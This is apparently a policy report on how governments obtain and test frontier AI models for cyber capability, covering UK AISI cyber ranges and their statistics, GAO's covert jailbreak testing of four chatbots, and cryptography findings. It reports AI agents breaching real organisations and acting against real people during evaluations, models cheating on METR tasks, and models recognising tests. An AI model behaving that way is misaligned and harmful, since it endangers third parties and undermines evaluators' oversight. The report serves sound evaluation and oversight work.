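UK AISI also relies on developers' consent. No British law obliges them to hand over a model, but the institute had access to Mythos Preview in April. Its larger budget helps, because it can offer developers skilled testing they might otherwise have to do themselves. Since CAISI isn't publishing results, British results have become some of the best public evidence from any government about American models. But most of the companies UK AISI depends on are American, so it has little leverage if one of them stops cooperating.

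The European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, under Article 92 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act. It can do so to investigate risks on a European scale, or to check whether a provider is complying with the law when the documents the Commission has requested are not enough. It must first consult a board of the member states. It can then demand access to the model through the company's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

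On paper, this power is much stronger than anything CAISI or UK AISI has, but it has limits for national security officials. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. The Commission's legal claim is therefore strongest for models that customers can already use, whereas the institutes sometimes get access months before release, though they have no legal right to it. The Act also leaves national security to the member states. The Commission can check whether a company manages its risks as the law requires, but it has no signals intelligence agency to test the model against secret techniques.

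Anthropic and OpenAI offered another route in September, when they said they would embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. These evaluators could watch tests as they run, see the failures and ask the engineers what surprised them. That is close to the access to logs and staff that governments usually lack, and it could start long before a model is finished. But the companies can limit the evaluators' access or dispense with them, as the Associated Press notes, and the evaluators have no general duty to tell the government anything. Such a pledge is most useful to officials if evaluators can report serious findings to the government without asking the company first.

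### How access fails

In April 2026 CISA, the agency that helps hospitals and power companies defend themselves, did not have access to Mythos. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* cites two sources who said the agency was not among the more than 40 organisations to which Anthropic had given the model. The NSA was using Mythos, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, was in a dispute with Anthropic, and CAISI was reportedly testing it. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's capabilities, so CISA's staff could relay the company's claims to a utility, but they couldn't test the model on the kind of equipment the utility runs.

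The reason is unclear. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director had just told Congress that its resources were more limited than he would like, so it may have been slow to ask. Cairncross and the Treasury were negotiating wider access for civilian agencies at the time. The episode shows that access for one part of a government doesn't automatically extend to the others. Six weeks later, Executive Order 14409 made CISA's parent department responsible for helping local hospitals, banks and utilities get access to covered models.

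An agency can also lose access it already has. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, a later version, during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls. Government policy helped cause that interruption, but a company could also cause one by ending a voluntary agreement or switching off a service. It could also replace the model with a new version, in which case the agency's results would describe a model that no longer exists. A copy on government computers gives better protection against all of these problems.

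Thirty days may also be too short to detect a rare capability. Suppose a model can take over one in every 700 programs it tries, roughly what Anthropic reported for Mythos on fully patched software. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − 1/700)ⁿ. Testers would have a 25% chance of seeing the capability in 200 attempts, 63% in 700, and 94% in 2,000.

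A shortage of people may be a bigger obstacle to making 2,000 attempts than computing time. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost less than $20 a run, but someone has to install the model securely, build realistic targets, learn how to get the best out of the model and check whether each apparent success is real. If installation takes a week and the final report another, about 16 days remain for testing. Haste is more likely to make testers underestimate the model than overestimate it, because a confirmed success proves that the model has the ability, while a failure may only mean that the testers ran out of time. An official who gets a reassuring report after a short test should ask how many attempts the testers made.

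The 30-day period is certainly too short for repairs, since software makers had fixed hardly any of the flaws Mythos found by the time Anthropic announced the model. At best, officials can learn during that time that many repairs are coming.

### A voluntary scheme or a binding one

The best argument for a voluntary scheme is the access it has already produced. Companies have given CAISI unreleased models with the safeguards off, which is more than the AI Act clearly entitles the Commission to. Voluntary cooperation also brings help that is hard to require by law, such as an engineer who will explain at short notice why a test keeps failing. A company compelled by law might supply only what the statute lists and communicate through its lawyers.

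A voluntary scheme was also quicker to set up. An executive order can direct government agencies, but a president needs authority from Congress to impose duties on private companies. In a 2023 order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers report their safety test results. The order did not make them hand over models, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. A lasting duty to provide access would probably need a new law.

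The argument for compelling developers to provide access is that one of them may refuse. If each of five developers has a 90% chance of cooperating, independently of the others, the chance that all five cooperate is 59%. In practice they watch each other, which could make refusals rarer or cause them to spread. The developer most likely to refuse is also the one officials should worry about most, since it may be in a hurry or have something to hide. Companies don't have to say whether they took part, so the public couldn't tell if one had already refused.

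Dependence on goodwill can also affect the testers, because an agency that fears losing access to the next model has a reason to assess the current one leniently. A cooperative company may fall weeks behind a rival that skips the test, whereas a binding rule would delay both.

A narrow legal duty seems better justified than leaving everything voluntary. Congress could require developers to notify the government of a model with advanced cyber capabilities and to supply a version without safeguards before anyone outside the company gets the model. Deeper cooperation could be left to agreements. This would not have to give the government a veto over release, although some critics argue that even the present scheme amounts to licensing. The duty would close the gap in the order's sequence and remove the advantage of refusing. It would not have helped CISA in April if the obstacle lay inside the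 government, and it would achieve little if the models went to a testing centre with $10 million a year and no permanent head.

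## Testing the model and reading the result

Once testers have a model with its safeguards off, they can start finding out what it is able to do. Officials usually want to know more than that, and a good answer to one of these questions can leave the others open:

- Can the model do the thing at all?
- Do the safeguards on the public version keep people from using that ability?
- Does the model let a real attacker do something he couldn't have done without it?

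A model might be able to break into a company's network, refuse every request to do so, and be of little use to a criminal gang that already has skilled hackers. Capability, refusal, and usefulness to attackers each need their own kind of test, and most published government results on cyber cover only capability.

### A cyber test from start to finish

Testers begin by choosing tasks. UK AISI has a suite of 95 short tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In a typical task, the model must exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", which proves that it got in. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

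High scores on short tasks can mislead, because an intruder has to get many steps right in a row. A model that succeeded at each of 32 steps 90% of the time, without retries, would complete the whole chain only about 3% of the time. Real models can retry a failed step, so this calculation understates their chance of success, but it shows why testers also use longer exercises.

For those they build a cyber range, a simulated computer network that they can safely let a model attack. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network, and the model has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps in nine milestones, which include stealing passwords, moving from machine to machine and reverse-engineering an unfamiliar program. The model starts with access to the network. UK AISI estimates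 that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

The testers then set a computing budget, usually in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On The Last Ones, each run could use up to 100 million tokens. The model repeatedly reasons about what to do, runs a command and reads the result, and the surrounding software condenses the record when it gets too long. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit, so a bigger budget would probably have improved its score. In a later UK AISI test, a typical run used 73 million tokens and cost $168. At that rate, 100 million tokens would cost about $230, and a foreign intelligence service could afford far more.

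Once the budget is set, the testers remove the model's safeguards or ask the developer to do so. In 2025, according to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the British government test models without guardrails for work on biological misuse.

Testers also have to run the test several times, because a model's output is partly random and one unlucky guess early in an attack can waste the rest of the run. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones in April 2026.

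Finally, the testers score the runs, either by the number of complete attacks or by the average number of steps completed. Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of its 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, never finished but averaged 16. Counting only complete attacks suggests that Mythos had a new ability. It is probably fairer to conclude from the averages that it was a good deal better at something older models could already partly do.

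### What ten runs can establish

Three successes in ten don't mean that the model's true success rate is 30%. The true rate is what the testers would find if they could repeat the same test indefinitely, and a small sample can miss it by a wide margin. Statisticians often use the Wilson interval to express this uncertainty. For k successes in n runs, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

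(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 of 10, the formula gives an interval from about 11% to 60%. The table applies it to UK AISI's main 2026 range results. Cooling Tower is a simulated industrial control system, and Zero Energy is a newer and better protected company network.

| Range | Model and date of the published result | Completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
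| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, December | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from one point in its training. The newer Mythos checkpoint seems to have succeeded twice as often as the old one on The Last Ones, but the two intervals overlap a lot. If the checkpoints were equally good and nine of their twenty combined runs succeeded, the newer one would get at least six of the nine by chance about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely, because no model had completed that range before.

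OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how little one run matters. Digital Watch gives its score on The Last Ones as 2 of 10, whereas UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the source of the May results, gives 3 of 10. An official shouldn't change any decision or rank GPT-5.5 against the April version of Mythos because of that difference.

A string of failures needs the same care. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten about 5% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. At $168 per attempt, that would cost roughly $50,000. A government could afford this, but few published tests include anywhere near 300 attempts.

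Testers can also misread why a model failed. The first Mythos checkpoint didn't complete the Cooling Tower range, but UK AISI pointed out that it had got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers, so the test had hardly measured its skill with industrial equipment. The failure therefore gave people responsible for power stations little reason for reassurance, and the newer checkpoint finished the range in May.

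### What the ranges lacked

The Last Ones had no active defenders and little of the defensive software that companies often use, and models lost no points for setting off alarms. A model's success rate there is a reasonable guide to how it would perform against small, badly defended networks that an attacker has already entered, but a poor one for a bank with a security team on duty.

UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps, to be harder than the earlier ranges. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency for cyber defence, helped review the security design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route for the attacker to find. The network belongs to a fictional research company and has separate zones for corporate, management and research systems, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated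 protection on its machines. The model started without a login and had to take administrative control of the research systems.

UK AISI expected no model released in 2026 to pass its hardest cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In results published on 1 December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical success for GPT-6 Astra took about 43 hours and cost about $429.

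However, a misconfigured router let the models reach internal servers directly, without first breaking into the machines on the edge of the network. All 23 successful runs shared this advantage. The intervals in the table account only for random variation between runs, so they do not reflect its effect, and more runs would not have removed it. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable, provided that model had the same advantage.

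Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits of the test. Nobody watched the network or responded to alerts, the testers had turned off one of Windows' main password protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Some of these gaps made the attack easier, but others may have made it harder, because real companies have forgotten old machines and careless staff. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

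The lack of defenders in the test probably matters most. In September, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%. Zero Energy didn't measure evasion. A model can become much better at getting through a network while remaining easy to notice, in which case only companies with alert security teams have gained some time. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, but he says the test doesn't prove they could evade a capable security team.

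UK AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). The test mainly covers the part of OpenAI's definition about carrying out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal, and the models devised techniques that UK AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The definition also requires a well-defended target, and it is debatable whether a network with no defenders qualifies. Still, a government body has now tested a claim that in September rested mostly on the company's own experts and its contractor, which should raise an official's estimate.

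Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* dates the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November, shortly before OpenAI released it. The public learned the result about two weeks after the release.

### Why one model can have several scores

A test measures a model together with the software around it, called the harness, which gives the model its tools, passes results back and controls what the model can keep in view. Changing the harness can change the score a lot. For ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, the ARC Prize Foundation published two GPT-6 Astra scores on the same day, 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working memory. The first score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, since all of them can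 use the standard harness. The second is a better guide to what a determined user could get out of Astra, so it matters more to an official worried about a capable adversary.

The scoring rules can matter even more. METR, a research non-profit, measures a model's time horizon by giving it many tasks, recording how long skilled people need for each, and estimating the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. The hours refer to human working time, so a model with a ten-hour time horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes. In June 2026 METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated by passing in a way the task's designers had not intended. The lowest figure counts cheating as failure, and the highest counts it as success.

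For someone who wants to know whether the model can do the work, 11.3 hours is the sensible figure to use. But an official assessing the model's hacking ability shouldn't ignore the cheating, since getting around a computer system's rules is close to hacking. The two higher figures are also far above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers measurements with its current tasks unreliable. Together, the three figures are a reason not to rely on this model's time horizon at all.

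UK AISI has a similar problem with its cyber time horizons, which use a stricter standard of 80% success. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so UK AISI couldn't tell how long a task would have to be before the model started to fail.

Estimates of the trend are also uncertain. In November 2025 UK AISI calculated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and nearly sixfold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Officials can be fairly confident that progress is rapid, but these two estimates, made three months apart, would give an agency very different dates for when models will reach a particular level.

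Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with tools, prompts, time and computing power. For the time horizons, UK AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allows on its ranges, so that it can compare new models with old ones. GPT-5.5 was fully reliable on five of the six longest tasks under that limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed. The restricted test is useful for drawing a trend line, but an official would be wrong to treat its results as the most GPT-5.5 could do.

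Leaked test items have the opposite effect, because a model can remember answers it saw in training. This may have inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, the public exploit-writing benchmark, so OpenAI built a replacement from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. Astra scored 39% on the replacement, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The new flaws may also be harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop. OpenAI reports that 39% is still far above GPT-5.6 Sol's result. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws, which it can't have remembered from published write-ups.

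Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. This is one reason OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its tests of Astra's behaviour doesn't establish that the model is reliable.

Small budgets, poor harnesses and safeguards left in place lead testers to underestimate a model, while leaked answers, the absence of defenders and mistakes like the faulty router lead them to overestimate it. An official can therefore often tell whether a published score is likely to be too low or too high, even if nobody can say by how much.

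### Do the safeguards hold?

To test the safeguards, testers need to use the same product as customers and behave like people with bad intentions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, did this in spring 2026 and published its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, on 18 November.

GAO's investigators tested the four most widely used American chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two to a bomb scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid, and didn't tell the companies. All four chatbots showed some resistance, such as refusing requests or removing information, but the investigators got past the safeguards on every one and obtained usable information in less than 12 hours each, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.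 GAO hasn't published the prompts or said which chatbot produced which plan.

The investigators asked outside experts to check the results, and GAO judged the plans "largely viable". IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that the plans had mistakes, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a proposed date when the event wasn't taking place. GAO also concluded that malicious actors following the plans "could have caused grave harm", as quoted in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. That conclusion goes further than the test allows, because GAO assessed whether the information would help with planning, not whether an attack would succeed.

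As GAO acknowledges, four trials are too few to estimate how often safeguards fail or to say whose are worst, but they are enough to refute a claim that the safeguards always work. Even if a safeguard stops 95% of attempts, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. It is therefore more useful to measure how much effort it takes to get through and whether the company notices in the meantime. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended.

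By that measure, safeguards have been improving. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that UK AISI's experts took minutes to find a universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any forbidden request) in one generation of models and several hours in the next. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. A few hours might deter a casual user, but it is little obstacle to a terrorist group or a foreign intelligence service.

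The companies replied that GAO had tested old products. GAO used the spring's ordinary consumer models, including the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more and gave safer answers. Nobody outside the company has verified this. The test is also fairly easy for a new model to pass, because it repeats old requests, and a real adversary would try new ones once those stopped working. A fairer test would let GAO's investigators spend another 12 hours on each of the current models.

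### Does the model help a real attacker?

Anthropic raised a different objection, that GAO hadn't shown a chatbot gave any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the investigation. OpenAI complained that the report didn't clearly separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had found elsewhere or already knew. Both objections are fair, and they make GAO's work weak evidence about how much a chatbot helps, though it is still good evidence about safeguards.

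The best way to measure how much AI helps people is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets it. In one such trial, 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a laboratory, some of them with AI models from mid-2025. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed the work (about four people out of 77), against 6.6% of those without it (about five out of 76).

Too few people succeeded for the trial to rule out a large effect from AI. A standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. At the top of that range, AI would have doubled the novices' success rate. The work may also have been so hard that help with individual steps rarely got anyone to the end. The British government was more worried in its December 2025 summary, which said AI systems could help non-experts succeed at lab work previously out of their reach, but didn't estimate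 the size of the effect.

The trial is good evidence against the claim that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It doesn't show whether the models of 2026 could, because they are considerably more capable and no one has published a similar trial of them. It also doesn't cover people with training, who might know enough to ask better questions and notice wrong answers.

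In cyber, officials can also look at real attacks. *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, techUK's summary of the NCSC's annual review for 2026, reports that none of the AI use the agency observed in real incidents enabled a new class of attack. Most successful attackers still used familiar weaknesses. But AI can still increase the damage by letting attackers carry out the old kinds of attack faster and against more victims, and the NCSC expects this to be AI's main effect. The findings also cover only the attacks the agency knew about.

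Zero Energy doesn't fill this gap, because UK AISI measured what the models could do alone, not how much they would help a human hacker. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* relays the institute's list of what a criminal would still have to do: get past the safeguards and monitoring, gain a first foothold in the victim's network, and avoid or outpace its security team. A state that stole the weights could skip the safeguards but would still have to do the other two.

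### Breaches outside the laboratory

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations while their developers were testing them. OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face in July. METR's investigation found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in a cyber evaluation had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest breach was in April.

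These incidents show that agents could get into at least some real organisations without a person directing the attack. No range can provide this evidence, whereas here nobody had simplified the victims' networks or removed their defenders for a test. UK AISI had concluded from The Last Ones that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them.

The incidents don't provide a success rate, though, because the 700 agents took part in a single attack, which counts as one success, and the public doesn't know how many other targets agents tried and failed to enter. The developers also supplied the computing power and the task, which a criminal would have to arrange. The incidents are also weak evidence about the safeguards on public products, because the agents were running inside the companies' own evaluations.

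UK AISI also had an incident that month. It explains that it was comparing two ranges and ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. The models had internet access and some of their safeguards were off. In 10 of the runs, or about 8%, agents took potentially harmful action against real people and organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. A fair comparison between them would need the number of runs each model had, and several of the actions may have come from one run.

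The actions began on 25 July, and the institute's monitoring flagged them on 28 July. UK AISI found no clear sign that agents would do the same outside a test, and it couldn't tell whether the agents had identified the people they were dealing with as real. For an official, the 8% is therefore a rate of misbehaviour under permissive conditions, not of successful attacks, and it wouldn't apply to an ordinary customer's use of the same models.

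Officials should be cautious about low scores, because a model with a mediocre result on a difficult test may still be able to break into an organisation whose defences are weaker than the test's. Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7 was among the models involved in the breaches. In the spring, that model had solved only 48.6% of UK AISI's expert-level tasks, well behind GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

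## Claims that outsiders cannot check: two cases from 2026

UK AISI published enough about Zero Energy for outsiders to learn that a faulty router had helped the models. Outsiders cannot learn such details when a test takes place on classified systems, or when a company finds a way to attack encryption and keeps the method secret. Most officials are outsiders in these cases, because only a few people see the evidence and everyone else hears about it from them.

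### "Almost all of our classified systems"

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described a private briefing with General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. According to Warner, Rudd said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks ...".

The Economist printed the quotation on 14 June, and it attracted little attention for about a week. Then it spread on social media as news that Anthropic's model had "hacked the NSA", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* recounts. On 21 June Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, wrote that he had quoted Warner accurately but that people had taken the line out of context. Mythos was part of an authorised exercise by a red team, a group that attacks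 its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. The NSA had issued no statement by 22 June, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

Part of the claim was lost at almost every step. The first two rows of the table are partly inference because nobody has published the test report or a record of the briefing.

| Step | What got through | What probably dropped out |
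|---|---|---|
| Testers to Rudd | A summary of the results | The record of each attempt, including failures |
| Rudd to Warner | "Almost all", "in hours" | The number of systems, the model's starting access and how much people helped |
| Warner to The Economist | One sentence, attributed to Rudd | Anything classified that would have explained it |
| The Economist to social media | The sentence alone | The fact that the NSA had authorised the attack |
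| Social media to "NSA confirms" | The agency's name | The fact that the agency had confirmed nothing |

Warner was arguing for faster testing of models before release, so he had a reason to pick the most striking line from the briefing. The public therefore heard the part that best suited his argument, though the line may still be true.

Warner's statement and Joshi's clarification are on the record. The press accounts agree that the NSA had authorised the test but disagree about its setting. Tom's Hardware describes simulated conditions in which Mythos worked alongside defensive tools, whereas IBTimes UK describes a drill on government networks. The NSA plausibly used replicas, because few agencies would test an experimental attacker on systems in daily use, but this is an inference. IBTimes UK also says that Warner spoke on 11 June, whereas Tom's Hardware says that the test took place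 that day. Both could be right only if the test, the briefing and Warner's remarks all happened within a day. The date matters because Tom's Hardware uses it to link the test to the export-control order that the government issued on 12 June.

Even an accurate quotation would leave most of an official's questions unanswered. "Our" could refer to the NSA, the Pentagon or the whole government, though the headlines assumed the NSA. "Almost all" could mean nine systems out of ten or 190 out of 200, and if the systems shared a flaw, finding it once might have been enough to break into them all. Classified networks normally have no direct connection to the internet, so somebody probably had to install Mythos inside them or give it a way in. The quotation is therefore poor evidence that a foreign hacker with the same model could break in from outside.

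It is also poor evidence about whether the systems were live. Suppose an official thinks live systems and replicas equally likely, and that Rudd would have used these words 90% of the time after a success on live systems and 80% of the time after a success on replicas. Hearing the words raises the probability that the systems were live only from 50% to 53%. The official still learns that the head of the NSA took a test of Mythos seriously enough to describe it to a senator in alarming terms. That fits UK AISI's finding that the model could get through a weakly defended network once inside, and it should somewhat raise the official's estimate of Mythos's capabilities.

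### What a discovery in cryptography could break

Outsiders also can't check the discoveries in cryptography that American AI companies disclosed to the government. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced the discoveries on 2 December but didn't say which cryptography they affect, and the danger depends heavily on that.

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, which is a long secret number. Two strangers on the internet don't start with a shared secret, so public-key cryptography gives each of them a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the owner has the private key that unscrambles it. Key pairs also make digital signatures possible, which prove who issued a payment order or a software update. A web browser typically uses public-key methods to agree on a shared key at the start of a connection, then uses faster encryption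 with that key for everything else.

These methods depend on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product, while elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. Cryptographers trust them because decades of attempts to solve them have failed, so a new mathematical idea can weaken a system that contains no programming mistakes. Everyone who uses the method would then have to replace it, because no simple patch would help.

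In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. Nobody is known to have built one. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum computers too. In 2024 NIST published its first post-quantum standards, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The puzzle an attacker has to solve looks like school algebra:

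b = As + e (mod q)

Here A is a public table of numbers, b is a public list of results, s is the secret, e is a list of small random errors, and "mod q" means that the numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. A computer could find s almost at once without the errors, but the usual method of solving equations magnifies them until the answer is useless.

The table A can be inconveniently large. With 512 unknowns, an unstructured table has 512 × 512, or 262,144, entries. The smallest version of ML-KEM instead builds its table from a repeating pattern determined by 1,024 numbers. This structured lattice is much more efficient to use, but an attacker might be able to exploit the pattern.

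Officials can't wait until somebody breaks the old encryption, because a spy agency can record encrypted traffic today, including the opening exchange that sets the key, and decrypt it years later. Some data will be exposed if x + y is greater than z, where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years the switch to new encryption takes, and z is the number of years until an adversary can break the old encryption. If an embassy switches at the end of 2030 and its cables must stay secret for 25 years, the old encryption has to last until the end of 2055.

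Executive Order 14412, "Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks", sets the US government's timetable. Trump signed it on 22 June, according to The Hacker News, the same day that NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) warned about AI and cyber risk more generally. Federal agencies have until 2035 to finish the switch, but the deadlines for their most important systems are 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for digital signatures. Key exchange sensibly comes first because an adversary who breaks it later can read old messages, whereas a forged signature is mostly useful for deceiving someone at the time it is forged.

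### Anthropic's lattice papers

The public scare began before anyone had published a result. On Friday 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major theoretical breakthrough in codebreaking was coming, though it wouldn't endanger systems in use. Two days later an Anthropic security engineer posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group. Speculation grew, and the engineer had to explain that the group was independent and that his post wasn't an announcement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

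In 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, reporting results found by unreleased Claude models. One contains a quantum method for attacking some of the structured-lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The other three increased the company's confidence in unstructured lattices. According to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026), Anthropic said it had tested whether the attack could threaten widely used systems and concluded that it couldn't, but it also said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

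The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) confirms that the attack is far slower than existing ones against the current standards. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break even the smallest versions of those standards. The group has 21 researchers, from institutions including MIT and Stanford. Anthropic sent the results to several of them on 16 November, which gave those researchers two weeks to study the findings. The group used AI models to help improve the attack and estimate how much computation it requires.

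An attack this slow can still be a serious result, because the discovery is about how the running time grows. The group gives the running time as n^O(log n) when the number of structured blocks stays fixed, where n is the size of each block. The exponent grows only with the logarithm of n. As an invented example, suppose an older attack took 2¹²⁸ steps at n = 256 and 2²⁰⁴⁸ at n = 4,096, while a new one took 2⁶⁴⁰ and 2¹⁴⁴⁰. The new attack would be far faster at the larger size but far slower at 256, the size people use. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks, so choosing a higher security level doesn't move a user into the range where the new attack is faster.

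The group expects the attack to improve soon but can't say whether the improvements will ever reduce the effort needed to break real systems. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far less effort. It also recommends choosing the highest security level each application can support, combining methods based on different mathematics, and making those methods easy to replace.

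The papers reported a result that made specialists less sure of the mathematics behind two government standards. Some people in the cryptocurrency business called the papers a "nothingburger", which is fair about the immediate danger but understates the importance of the result.

### Discoveries without names

The government issued its warning two days later, in documents that varied in tone. In a press release, the NSA called the threat "significant" and wanted operators to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods, but in a joint statement with CISA and the National Cyber Director, it saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true, because a threat might justify hurrying now without being both immediate and widespread. Examples would be a discovery that nobody can use for five years, or an attack that already works but only on a few obscure systems.

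*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA has told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. The list doesn't necessarily show what the companies found, because the NSA had never approved those methods for national security systems and so had reason to want them removed anyway. Its guidance also doesn't describe them as broken.

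Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle strongly supported the government's advice in a joint statement the same day. Officials shouldn't treat this as confirmation of the discoveries, because the companies endorsed a migration that most cryptographers already favoured and gave no evidence about the discoveries themselves.

Headlines went further than the agencies had. The agencies described "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems", but Tangermann (2026) ran under the headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported experts' view that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. This was a useful correction, but the lack of public evidence is only mildly reassuring because the people who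 have the evidence are withholding it.

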